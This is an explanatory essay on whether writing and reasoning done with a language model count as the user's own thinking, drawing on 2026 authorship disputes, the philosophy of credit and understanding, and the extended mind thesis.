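# Whether Work Done with a Language Model Counts as the User's Own Thinking

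## The dispute and the tools it compares

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from what came before. Well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Many people now write, analyse or argue with the help of an LLM, and many of them hold that the thinking in the result is still their own. They usually compare the model to a keyboard, a calculator or a chess engine, and argue that nobody supposes a calculator does its owner's thinking. Critics reply that a program able to write the whole argument is different. The disagreement is partly philosophical, about what makes a thought somebody's own, and partly empirical, since experiments can measure how far people adopt what a machine proposes.

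### Three cases from 2026

On 24 August 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* published an opinion article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller attacking Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's attempts to hold down yields on US government bonds. Readers ran the article through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote, and one posted a score of 100 percent. "Of course I used AI," Druckenmiller told NOTUS for its article *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. He said he now writes everything that way "for the same reason I use a calculator when I do math problems." On why anyone should care, he said, "My name is on the piece. It's my message." He denied that AI had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions.

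Paul Gigot, who runs the *Journal*'s opinion pages, defended Druckenmiller, saying that what mattered was whether an article "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing to make it. The *Journal* added no note about AI, even after the admission, according to a report in Jewish World Review, and Druckenmiller faced little beyond some mockery. Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026) pointed out that the *Financial Times* had taken a harder line that same month. When the *Financial Times* learned that the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann had used AI to condense a longer draft of his column, it put a notice at the top saying that its code prohibits this.

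Santiago Schnell, the provost (chief academic officer) of Dartmouth College, fared much worse. In August he published a *Washington Post* column on AI and cheating that urged universities to distinguish what students can do alone from what they can do with AI. The news site Semafor ran the column through Pangram and got a score of 100 percent. Schnell replied that he had written it "based on my own thinking" and had then used ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments" and check the grammar (Palmer, *Dartmouth Provost’s ‘AI Dependency’ Sparks Backlash*, 2026). The student newspaper tested his other publications from that year and reported a median score of 96 percent (The Dartmouth, *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’*, 2026).

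The college's president then appointed a five-member committee, which read the logs of Schnell's college Claude account rather than rely on AI detectors. Its report, Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026), concluded that he had used AI to "meaningfully alter his writing", had failed to disclose this where publishers required it, and "was not forthcoming" about it. The report identified two breaches, one involving the newspaper column and the other a paper on chemical kinetics. While revising the paper, he had asked Claude to write an expert referee's report, correct the manuscript and code files, fix a figure, and say whether any scientific problem should prevent submission. He later told the journal that he had used ChatGPT but did not mention Claude. He also withheld the logs of his personal accounts, so the committee had only a partial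 record.

Schnell resigned on 28 October, less than two weeks before a faculty vote of no confidence (Palmer, 2026, *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use*). The president called the resignation "his decision" in Dartmouth College's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026). She had asked the committee about publishers' rules, how he used AI, his honesty and college policy, but not whether the ideas were his. The committee's summary of its findings does not address that question either.

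The Danish case caused the loudest public dispute, though its facts were the mildest. The entrepreneur Martin Thorborg made his autobiography by recording 25 to 30 hours of speech, which an AI transcribed and divided into chapters (Panduro, 2026, *Thorborg amok på minister*). In late October the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, confronted him on a television debate programme and concluded that, in that case, he had not written the book himself (Bjerre, 2026, *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*). Two months earlier she had warned more broadly that AI might come to threaten Danes' ability to express themselves meaningfully (Politiken, 2026, *Kulturminister vil forhindre 'sproglig forarmelse' som følge af ai*). Thorborg expressed regret for his conduct in the debate, and by 1 December the two had made peace after what he called a constructive meeting (Madsen, 2026, *Fra fjender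 til venner*).

Pangram's scores set off the first two scandals, so it matters how much such a score can prove. A company spokesperson put the false-positive rate at 0.01 percent in Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, or one human-written text in 10,000. If that is right, a false alarm about any particular column is unlikely, but a detector run on a million honest student essays would still wrongly flag about a hundred. ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026) noted that Schnell's writing from before ChatGPT's release in 2022 came out as human, which makes it less likely that the program mistook his ordinary style for AI writing. Such evidence is good reason for suspicion but not proof, and some people have been badly hurt when the two were confused. Dhawan (2026), in *AI writing is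 A-ok if you’re a billionaire*, describes novelists who lost book deals over accusations they had not admitted.

Pangram examines wording, and even a perfect detector of AI wording could not establish who did the thinking. A man who dictates his life story for 30 hours and has a model tidy every sentence could score near 100 percent, while a columnist who takes his whole argument from a chatbot and rewrites it in his own words could score near zero.

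### What the tools do

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the user's request and everything written so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, perhaps a thousand times for a page or two. The probabilities come from training, in which developers first fit the model to an enormous body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

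This loop uses the same process to change wording and content, so a request to "improve clarity" can return a claim the writer never made. The help varies widely with the request. One sample acknowledgement in Dartmouth College's *Guidelines on using Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for Coursework* covers an essay for which the student asked Claude only to point out typographical and grammatical errors. Another covers code and charts that ChatGPT helped to create. Near the other extreme, a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that AI can give reasonable responses to "almost any written assignment in our undergraduate curriculum", as Higher Ed Dive reported.

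A reader therefore learns very little from the statement "I used AI." According to the published description, Thorborg supplied the content and left the typing and some of the ordering to the AI. Schnell's logs cover everything from where to place a figure's legend to whether the science is sound. The reports on Druckenmiller include none of his prompts, so an outsider can't tell whether he used AI to word a finished argument or to produce an argument for his opinion.

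The tools to which LLMs are compared are much narrower. A keyboard enters the characters the user types. Autocorrect replaces what someone typed with the word it estimates they meant. Predictive text offers words or phrases the user has not yet typed. A calculator works out the answer to a sum the user has set. A chess engine evaluates positions and ranks possible moves. Some of these tools, though not the keyboard, make suggestions, meaning words, moves or reasoning steps that the user may accept, change or reject. An LLM can do something like each of these jobs, so every comparison seems right at first.

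### Thinking, credit and answerability

People in these quarrels often answered a charge that nobody had made, because they treated three separate questions as one. The first is whether the person did the thinking. The second is whether they deserve credit, meaning praise for a result because their own ability explains it. The third is whether they must answer for the result, by defending it and taking the blame if it is wrong.

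Whether someone is responsible for a text, deserves credit for it, and did the thinking behind it are separate questions, and their answers can differ for the same text. A minister who reads out an adviser's speech about a policy the adviser devised is responsible for every word. She deserves no credit for the phrasing, and whether she did any of the thinking depends on what happened beforehand. A student who works through a proof alone and gets it wrong has done all the thinking himself, but there is little to praise in the result.

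Druckenmiller's "My name is on the piece" answers the third question by accepting responsibility, which most of his critics did not doubt he did. Gigot also switches between questions in his defence. Whether the article made an "original argument" depends on who did the thinking, but his evidence was that nobody could doubt it was Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion", and a person can sincerely hold an opinion that someone else worked out for him. Stampe's remark was about who wrote the book, which affects credit for the prose but has hardly any bearing on whose life and recollections the book contains. The mismatch was plainest at Dartmouth, where Schnell kept insisting that the thinking was his while the committee was examining disclosure and candour. He could have been right about his ideas and still have broken the publishers' rules.

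The question about thinking is the hardest of the three because "own" is unclear. It could mean that the thought first arose in the user, that the user's reasons guided it, that the user understands it, or that the user will vouch for it. Comparisons with older tools seem to offer a way around that difficulty.

### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy starts from a case that everyone already agrees about. It points out that a disputed case shares certain features with the agreed one, and concludes that the same verdict applies. In outline:

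1. The familiar case has features F and verdict V.
2. The disputed case also has features F.
3. So the disputed case has verdict V.

The argument works only if the shared feature, F, is the reason the familiar case received its verdict, V. Other resemblances don't strengthen the argument, and a single difference can defeat it if the verdict depended on that difference.

Schnell's most careful defender, Hendershott (2026), compares his use of AI to the copy editing of her ninth book in *Dartmouth Sacrifices Its Provost to the AI Panic*. Her editor fixed grammar, caught wrong dates and percentages, flagged unclear arguments and rewrote some sentences, but Hendershott says "the ideas are all mine." She argues that Schnell used AI as an editor, so his ideas remained his.

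Everyone accepts the verdict about the copy editor because of how she and the author worked, not because she is human, since a human who wrote the chapters would be a ghostwriter. On Hendershott's own account, the editor left the content alone and tracked her changes, and the author went through them and responded. Some of the requests in Schnell's logs fit this description. He told Claude to let him know what it changed so that he could look it over, and his request to remove a redundant legend from a figure is ordinary editing. But the comparison doesn't extend to the disputed uses, because copy editors don't write mock referee reports on chemical kinetics or advise on whether the science holds up.

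Because the copy editor analogy fails, it isn't evidence for either conclusion. Schnell asked Claude for judgements, but he may have weighed everything it told him against his own expertise and rejected most of it.

Gigot preferred to compare AI to a ghostwriter. In a column that To Vima summarised, he argued that politicians and executives have long had professional help with their articles, and that using AI to polish an essay is not fundamentally different. The analogy works for one of the three questions but not for another. It is a decent defence of publishing Druckenmiller, because readers of a guest column want a particular person's view, and that person vouches for it, whoever arranged the sentences. But it does not support the claim that Druckenmiller did the thinking, because ghostwriters vary widely in how much of the thinking they do. Gigot forbids his own staff to draft with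 AI, because he thinks readers should be able to trust that the staff's ideas and writing are their own.

Druckenmiller's calculator comparison also depends on why calculators are harmless. If they are harmless because they save labour, then LLMs are harmless too, but so is paying a stranger to write the article. If they are harmless because the user has already chosen a question with one right answer, the comparison holds for some requests to an LLM but not for "Write my case against the Treasury", which has no single right answer.

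### Whether such tools extend or dilute a person's thinking

Two general positions underlie the analogies. The first is that these tools extend a person's thinking. People already think with a language they did not invent and concepts they learned from others, and their teachers, books and editors shape what appears under their names. Bjerre argues from this that what matters is how person and machine divide the labour, and whether the person can still understand, evaluate, redirect and answer for the result. Bjerre calls it "the wrong arithmetic" to count how much of the mental work stayed inside one head. Writing weakened memory, as Plato's King Thamus feared, but it also made book-length argument possible. An LLM can go further, since a writer can put an objection to it and get a reply while still working out the argument. On this view, someone who uses a model well does more thinking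 than before, and that thinking is their own because they direct it.

The opposing position is that the tools dilute a person's thinking in ways the person can't easily notice. Requarth (2026), in *Feels like thinking*, examines the tasks that Schnell said he had kept for himself, including developing the ideas, evaluating the evidence and deciding what appears in the final text. Requarth observes that each task consists of dozens of small judgement calls with more than one defensible answer. A model can influence any of these calls by making a good case for one option. The user finds the case reasonable and agrees, which feels just like making up their own mind. A sincere claim that "the ideas were mine" is therefore weak evidence that they were, even from an expert who rejected many other suggestions.

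The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Bjerre accepts that AI can make people less capable, and Requarth drafted his essay with Claude's help and promised readers a full account of its influence. They disagree about how much a user's approval counts. People who accept a suggestion are using their own judgement if they would have rejected a worse one, and the tool has given them more to judge. But if they would have accepted the opposite suggestion just as readily, their approval is a formality and the tool has determined the choice.

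## What makes a thought someone's own

To ask whether someone would have accepted the opposite suggestion is to apply one of four tests that people use, often without noticing which, when they want to know whether a thought is somebody's own:

- By the origin test, a thought is yours if it first arose in you.
- By the control test, it is yours if your own reasons steered it, so that different reasons would have changed it.
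- By the understanding test, it is yours if you can explain it, apply it to new cases and say what would refute it.
- By the answerability test, it is yours if you stand behind it and others can ask you to defend it.

The last three tests draw on philosophers who were writing about desire, belief and morality, not software, so the wording is not theirs.

### Where the idea came from

The origin test supports a short argument against anyone who took an idea from a book, a friend or a chatbot:

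1. You got the idea from someone or something else.
2. An idea that you got from elsewhere is not a product of your own thinking.
3. A thought is your own only if it is a product of your own thinking.
4. So the idea is not your own.

Premise 1 is true of nearly everything an educated person believes. Hardly anyone has worked out from observations that the earth goes round the sun. People learn it from teachers, who learned it from other teachers. If premise 2 were also true, almost nobody would have a thought of their own.

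If a critic reserved the word "own" for the rare ideas that nobody had before, the word would mean "original" and would no longer distinguish people who use a chatbot from people who use a library.

It is better to reject premise 2. A student might read Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes and satisfy herself that each step follows. She has taken the idea from Euclid, but she has also thought her way to the conclusion.

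The comparison with books and teachers doesn't answer every version of the argument, though. A textbook's author did not know the reader's question, so the reader still had to decide which of the book's ideas applied and what followed from them. Someone who asks an LLM the question can get that last step as well. A critic can therefore drop the claim about ideas in general and object only that the step to this particular conclusion happened outside the person. That objection is harder to answer, but the source of the step still doesn't determine whether the conclusion is the person's own. A tutor sometimes supplies the last step too, and the pupil may find a gap in it and repair it, or may just copy it down.

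A thought is not someone's own just because it arises in them, either. In *Reasons and Passions*, Scanlon (2002) quotes the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who denies that we should identify a person with "everything that goes on in his mind". A leg spasm happens in someone's body but is not something they do, and Frankfurt thought that some mental events are like spasms. A sudden urge to shout in a quiet theatre, for example, may not be part of what the person thinks. The phrase "in you" also implies that thinking stays inside the body. Defenders of the extended mind thesis reject this. They claim that things outside the body can be part of a person's thinking and not only aids to it.

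The test still has some appeal because what occurs to people unprompted shows what they care about. Scanlon imagines a husband who is sure that his wife's feelings matter but never thinks of them spontaneously when he makes plans, so he reminds himself to consider them. His wife could reasonably regret that he needs the reminder. An editor may likewise care whether a columnist noticed the weak point in a policy or needed someone to point it out, even if the columnist now sees it clearly.

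### Whose reasons steered it

The control test comes from accounts of responsiveness to reasons. Scanlon calls beliefs and intentions "judgment-sensitive attitudes". Rational people form these attitudes when they judge that there is compelling reason to, and give them up when they judge that there is compelling reason against them. An itch is not such an attitude, because no argument will make it stop. The test is whether a belief changes when the reasons for it change. A man who thinks a bridge is safe because of an inspection report should reconsider if the report turns out to cover another bridge. If he would still believe the bridge is safe, the report did not control his belief.

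A person can have this kind of control even when they couldn't have decided otherwise. In one of Scanlon's examples, someone considers whether the prospect of many broken bones counts against jumping from a moving car. The answer is so clear that he couldn't decide otherwise, yet the decision is up to him because it depends on his judgement. The same is true of a mathematician who follows a proof and finds she has to accept the theorem.

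Scanlon also separates three parts of reasoning. A consideration can seem to people to be a reason, they can assess whether it really is a good one, and they can opt for one of several options that good reasons support. Someone annoyed with a colleague may see the fact that an incident is embarrassing as a reason to mention it at a meeting, then judge that it is no reason at all. An outside suggestion can affect any of these steps. It can make a consideration seem weighty, supply a ready-made assessment of it, or make one acceptable option more prominent than the others. Loss of control is hardest to detect in opting, because the person can truthfully give good reasons for whichever option they took. Most of Requarth's small judgement calls are of this kind.

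Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, applies a similar standard to work made with generative AI. Cao argues that a person is the author only if their reasons shape how the work develops, so having the first idea or making the final selection is not enough. The argument starts from "meaningful human control", a standard from the ethics of automation with two conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons. The second, tracing, is that some identifiable person understands what the system can do and their own role.

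Cao finds tracking too static for creative work, since people often discover what they think while working. A writer may begin with one thesis, find that it fails and finish with another. Cao therefore allows the person's reasons to change, provided that the person weighs the new reasons and that those reasons alter what happens next instead of justifying it afterwards. The person must also be able to take the work in a direction that the system did not offer. If someone asks for a picture of a cat in boots and gets exactly that, the result meets only a thin version of tracking, because the system's defaults may have determined everything else about the picture.

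The control test is hard to apply in practice because it depends on what would have happened if the reasons had been different, and a finished text contains no record of that. Experimenters can vary what a tool proposes and compare groups of people, but nobody can observe what a particular columnist would have written if the tool had proposed something else.

### What a person who understands can do

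Alison Hills, a philosopher who works on moral understanding, describes understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a claim is true can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can infer the claim from the reasons and supply the reasons when they hear only the claim. They can also do both for similar cases that nobody has explained to them.

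Knowing why something is so takes much less than understanding why. A person can learn from a reliable economist that a housing scheme failed because it held rents below the cost of repairs, and still be unable to do anything further with the information. She couldn't say, for instance, whether a scheme with a repair subsidy would have failed too. The understanding test adds one ability to Hills's list, being able to say what would refute the claim, because the disputed texts are mostly arguments about fact and policy.

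*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that Hills's conception is too narrow, partly because it cannot account for the importance of first-personal experience in reaching moral understanding. The objection is plausible. Someone who was bullied at school may recognise cruelty where others miss it and still explain it badly. A glib speaker can repeat a good explanation without grasping it, so how someone handles an unfamiliar case is usually better evidence of understanding than how eloquently they discuss a familiar one.

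### What a person stands behind

Frankfurt's best-known examples are two drug addicts. Both crave the drug, but the unwilling addict wants the craving not to move him to action, while the willing addict is content that it does. Only the willing addict identifies with his desire. Frankfurt later treated identification as a decision, which he illustrated with someone who adds up a column of figures and checks the total twice. They could keep checking forever, since each check could itself be checked. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the person eventually decides that no further checking is warranted and commits to the answer, even if they accept that they may later have reason to revise it.

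The philosopher Richard Moran describes what such a commitment involves for belief. If someone asks a woman whether she believes that rents will fall, she normally considers whether they will fall rather than examining herself. Moran calls this transparency, because she answers a question about her mind by answering a question about the world. Transparency can fail. A patient may accept her therapist's evidence that she believes her brother betrayed her, and report the belief as a fact about herself, yet be unable to say for herself that he did betray her. She has learned that she has the belief without having decided whether it is true. Moran calls a statement of belief that carries this commitment an avowal, and he thinks no amount of evidence about oneself can replace it.

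The same contrast applies to a signed text. A columnist who has to reread his column to find out what he thinks about interest rates is treating the column as evidence about himself. If he can reach its conclusion by thinking about interest rates, he can avow that conclusion.

Sincerely standing behind a claim requires more than taking public responsibility for it. A press officer must answer for a statement that she privately thinks is false, but it is not her view. It requires less than understanding the claim, since people sincerely stand behind plenty of claims that they defend badly. Cao similarly describes an author as someone who can defend the work, respond to challenges, and revise or retract it.

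Being answerable for an attitude is different from controlling it, though the two are easy to confuse because we ask people to justify their beliefs on the assumption that beliefs respond to judgement. Scanlon argues that an attitude can still belong to a person when that control fails. In his most extreme case, a neuroscientist alters a man's brain so that he becomes angry whenever he sees certain people. On reflection the man thinks his anger is unjustified, but he still has it. Scanlon concludes that he has become a worse person, just as he would have if bitter experience had changed him. "What matters is the content of the attitudes, not their origin", he writes, and he adds that their susceptibility to rational control does not matter either. So, for the purpose of moral assessment, an attitude can belong to someone who neither reasoned his way to it nor endorses it. The man in this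 case plainly did not do the thinking, but that is a narrower question than whether the anger is his.

### Four hard cases

In ordinary life the tests agree often enough that nobody has to choose between them. They come apart in these cases:

| Case | Origin | Control | Understanding | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proof learned by heart | No | No | No | Yes, though the defence would be poor |
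| A ghostwriter's speech that the speaker fully believes | No | Only if she would have rejected a speech she had reason to reject | Depends on the speaker | Yes |
| A solution that arrives in a dream | Yes | Doubtful on arrival, yes after checking | Only after working it through | Yes, after adopting it |
| A friend's argument that one now defends better than the friend | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a student can recite from memory every line of the proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction. The proof starts with the assumption that it is a fraction, a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even, and therefore a is even. If a is written as 2c, then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c² and b is even too, which contradicts the assumption that a/b was in lowest terms.

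If asked about the square root of 3, he might guess that he should replace "even" with "divisible by 3", and that works. But if he makes the same kind of substitution for 4, he will "prove" that the square root of 4 is not a fraction, although it is 2. A student who understood the proof would see that the step from a² to a fails there, since 2² is divisible by 4 and 2 is not. He would have recited a flawed proof just as confidently, so he also lacks control. His trust in his teacher may have been reasonable, but he believes the theorem because of that trust and not because he followed the reasoning.

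The speaker is harder to classify, because she could have come to fully believe the speech in very different ways. Perhaps the ghostwriter spent a week interviewing her, and she struck out a paragraph on tariffs because it contradicted what she knew about the factories in her district. In that case her reasons shaped the speech, although she wrote none of it. Or perhaps she read it once in the car, found it convincing, and would have found a speech for the other side convincing too. The thinking is hers in both cases under the answerability test, but only in the first under the control test.

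An idea that comes in a dream originates with the dreamer, but nobody seems to direct the thinking. Suppose a chemist wakes with the structure of a molecule in mind. Her years of work may have shaped the dream, so that different evidence would have produced a different one, but she can't yet say whether the idea is any good. She makes it her own in the other senses as she draws the structure, compares it with her data and, like the person adding figures in Frankfurt's example, decides that she has checked enough.

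The friend's argument has surely become the defender's own once she can answer objections that the friend can't. Yet it fails the origin test, while the chemist's unchecked dream passes. This is a good reason to use the origin test to decide who had an idea first, but not who did the thinking. The answerability test determines whose view something now is, but it is too easy to pass to show who did the thinking. A person can pass it in all four cases, including the recited proof, whether they did a great deal of thinking or none.

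Control and understanding give similar results in these cases, but a person can have one without the other. A patient who chose her surgeon after checking his record, and who would drop his advice if a second surgeon disagreed, has control over her belief that she needs the operation, though she couldn't explain why she needs it. A man raised in a political party may explain its tax policy very well and apply it to new cases, though no argument would have made him reject it. People can come to understand a conclusion after they have settled on it, so understanding doesn't prove that they reasoned their way to it. Control is the better test of who did the thinking. Understanding is still useful evidence because it is much easier to examine, and it is also valuable in itself to anyone who will need the idea again.

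### Credit for getting it right

Whether someone deserves credit for a success depends on why they succeeded. The philosopher Ernest Sosa gives the example of an archer. Her shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of her skill. Suppose one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and a second gust blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, so she deserves no credit for the bullseye. Similarly, Sosa thinks a true belief is knowledge when the believer got it right because of their competence.

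This account offers an answer to the old puzzle of why knowing something is better than merely being right. Linda Zagzebski pointed out that a true belief is no better simply for having come from a reliable method, just as a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*. Sosa and John Greco hold that knowledge is more valuable than mere true belief because it is the knower's achievement.

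Jennifer Lackey's best-known objection concerns a visitor named Morris, who has just arrived at the railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for the way to the Sears Tower. The stranger, who knows the city extremely well, tells him it is two blocks east, and Morris believes it. Lackey argues that Morris now knows where the tower is, but that the stranger's familiarity with Chicago explains why he is right far more than any ability of his own does. If so, people can have knowledge for which they deserve little or no credit.

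The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Sosa gives Morris partial credit, as a quarterback gets partial credit for a touchdown pass that also depended on his team. Greco came to treat knowledge passed from speaker to hearer as a joint achievement of the two. Wayne Riggs doubts that Morris knows at all, because Morris would be out of line if someone soon asked him the way and he simply asserted the answer. Riggs also distinguishes two meanings of credit, since a true belief can be attributable to a person without being something to praise them for.

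Sosa is less strict about ordinary knowledge. In the 3:16 interview *the virtue epistemologist*, he ties its standard to how likely a belief is to be true given that it is held by human beings, "including strangers that one can ask for directions".

Lackey answers her critics that any standard for credit low enough to include Morris will also include people who are right by luck. In one of her examples, a student works for three days on a long proof. Her roommate secretly removes a negation sign one night and adds another the next. The two changes cancel out, and the student reaches a true conclusion. Lackey argues that the student surely deserves some credit for the conclusion but was too lucky to count as knowing it, so partial credit is not enough for knowledge.

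The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who defines knowledge in terms of credit. It matters less for deciding how much credit someone deserves, since all sides can accept that this varies with the work the person did. Lackey herself allows that a patient who researches a doctor's background before relying on her opinion may deserve some credit for being right. In the earlier cases, the friend deserves credit for finding the argument, the person who now defends it better for the defence, and the student who recites the proof for remembering it.

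Ordinary talk of authorship tends to hide these divisions. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, notes that calling someone an author identifies where a work came from, assigns credit and blame for it, and grounds ownership rights. These need not all go to the same person. Credit and blame can also separate, since help may reduce the praise a writer deserves without reducing the blame.

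How much credit people give also depends on what they take for granted. Greco argues that people tend to explain an event by citing whatever was abnormal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a tiger that wanders into the lobby of a Manhattan apartment building. People would say the tiger caused the panic, although the panic also depended on their fear of tigers. People don't mention the spellchecker when explaining why a novel is good. If help from LLMs becomes equally unremarkable, they may stop mentioning that too, and writers would then get more credit without doing more of the thinking.

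## Whether a tool can be part of the thinker

The extended mind thesis holds that something outside the body can be part of a person's thinking. If that is right, some of what happens in an LLM might literally be its user's thinking, even if an idea first appeared on a screen. Most people who argued about Druckenmiller and Schnell assumed instead that the person and the tool are separate, so that whatever came from the tool was not the person's own thinking.

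### Inga, Otto and the notebook

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Players often rotate a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. This takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating the shape in the imagination takes about a second. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates images as fast as the computer does. They think the implant's work is clearly on a par with ordinary imagining, and that the button differs from the implant only in being outside the skull. Under their general rule, the parity principle, a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking if it happened inside the head.

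Clark and Chalmers argue that beliefs, as well as processes, can extend outside the head. They compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He finds the same address there and sets off too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address, since people don't lose their beliefs when they stop thinking about them. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also had the belief before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers.

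Clark and Chalmers reject the reply that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook. They think it adds a pointless step to the explanation of everything he does, like explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin whose brain and body are exactly like Otto's but who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, and so walks there. If beliefs explain where the two men go, the men have different beliefs even though their brains and bodies are the same. Gertler, a critic of the thesis, calls this claim about beliefs more contentious than the one about processes.

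Clark and Chalmers don't think that every handy source of information qualifies. They list four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case:

- It is constantly present, in that he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can easily reach the information in it.
- He automatically trusts what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

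They regard the first three as crucial but call the fourth "arguable", because people might acquire beliefs they never consciously endorsed, perhaps through subliminal perception.

### What Clark asks of people who use AI

Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that it is human nature to "build hybrid thinking systems" from biological and non-biological parts, and that recognising this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he also asks users to practise "extended cognitive hygiene", critical habits that ensure the thinking they hand over improves their own instead of degrading it.

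In Frankel's (2025) article *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, Clark recommends treating AI like a colleague who sometimes has great ideas and is sometimes "entirely off the rails". He also advises people to do as much thinking as they can before turning to it. He considers it fairly safe to let AI gather publicly available information, though users should still double-check the results.

Clark says that people who think first write more interesting and original essays. Frankel links this claim to an experiment in which volunteers wrote an essay unaided and then rewrote it with ChatGPT, and their brain connectivity stayed high. The experiment is weak support for the claim because connectivity doesn't measure originality. The main study also had only 54 participants, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) notes that a published comment has documented problems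 with the study's analysis.

### An LLM, a calculator and a phone keyboard

The four conditions give different results for the three tools.

| Condition | LLM | Calculator | Phone keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantly present | For some users and some tasks | Usually to hand, but people often do without it | Yes, for typing on the phone |
| Easily reached | Yes, with a connection | Yes | Yes, often without asking |
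| Automatically trusted | Often, but unwisely | Yes | More for corrections than for predictions |
| Endorsed in the past | Rarely | The method perhaps, but not the answer | Only for words the user has added or often types |

Whether a tool is constantly present depends on the user's habits as well as the device. Nearly everyone with a phone carries a calculator, yet many still work out restaurant tips in their heads. Clark and Chalmers say a personal organiser counts less clearly as part of its owner's mind if the owner sometimes answers "I don't know" without looking in it. By that standard, an LLM could count as part of Druckenmiller's mind only while he is writing, which he says he always does with AI. It would not count for someone who opens a chatbot twice a month.

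Access is easy in all three cases, though the user of an LLM has to know what to ask. A phone keyboard is easier still because its suggestions appear unasked, but the difficulty is that the user doesn't decide to consult it. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a chatbot that receives passages from 58 of Clark's publications before it answers. They concluded that it isn't an extended system, because a separate program triggers the search, whereas Otto himself decides to open his notebook. They were asking about the boundaries of the chatbot, not of its user, but the same contrast holds between someone who asks an LLM a question and someone whose phone proposes the next word before they have thought of one.

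Automatic trust is reasonable for a calculator, which almost never gets a sum wrong. People also accept many of a keyboard's corrections without checking them, but they have to choose a predicted word before it enters the text. Margondai and colleagues argue that people should not automatically endorse an LLM's output, because it often sounds confident when it is wrong. Unlike Otto, who doesn't fact-check his notebook, a careful user fact-checks an LLM. Margondai and colleagues conclude that a well-used LLM is "consulted, not extended".

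The fourth condition rules out most of what an LLM writes. Each entry is in Otto's notebook because he once judged it true. An LLM composes its answer when the user asks, so the user has usually never seen the sentence before, let alone accepted it. Exceptions include requests to find a passage in the user's own notes. A calculator's answer, such as 347 × 29 = 10,063, is usually new to its user too, but the user may have learned and accepted the method at school, and the method allows only one answer.

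The newsletter *Reclaim your extended mind* says that its writer's own AI workspaces fit the conditions almost perfectly, and mentions the time he spent building them. But approving of a system is different from endorsing what it will later produce, and Otto had endorsed the information in his notebook.

Even if we drop the fourth condition, as Clark and Chalmers allow, an LLM isn't a store of its user's beliefs. Otto's notebook entry exists before he looks it up, but an LLM generates its answer only when asked, and may answer the same question differently next time. The claim about processes is more promising. Clark and Chalmers describe a philosopher who thinks best by writing and develops her ideas as she goes. A person who puts an objection to an LLM, reads the reply and rewrites a paragraph is doing something similar.

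The parity principle needs the other conditions, because on its own it would count too much as a person's own thinking. It seems to count an LLM's reply as the writer's thinking, since everyone would call the reply thinking if it had occurred in her head. But the same is true of a colleague's reply, and nobody concludes that the colleague's thinking is hers. Clark and Chalmers accept that one person's mental states could partly depend on another's in this way, as in an unusually interdependent couple, but only with a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility.

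*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) makes the bolder claim that an AI system working in the background on tasks such as scheduling and communication becomes part of the user's mind if the user and the system adapt to each other, the system does the same job as the corresponding mental function, and the two are causally coupled. Anyone who disagrees must either reject functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the job it does, or name something that such a system lacks.

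### Objections to the thesis

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that notebooks and similar tools can be coupled to thinking without being part of it. Coffee may help a novelist write, but it is not part of her imagination. In *The Extended Mind*, a collection edited by Menary (2010), they joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also argue that these tools lack something thinking requires, which is states that have meaning in themselves. Marks on paper have meaning only because people use them in certain ways.

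Clark replies, in the same collection, that a single neuron doesn't think either. The claim is that a larger system that may include the pencil may think, not that the pencil itself does. *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition*, a further answer to him, grants that thinking could in principle extend beyond the skull, so the dispute is mainly about whether it does in cases like Otto's.

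Clark's reply answers the joke but not the whole objection. He still needs a standard for deciding which coupled things are parts of the system and which merely help it, and the four conditions are the best-known attempt at one. So using an LLM heavily is not enough to make it part of anyone's mind.

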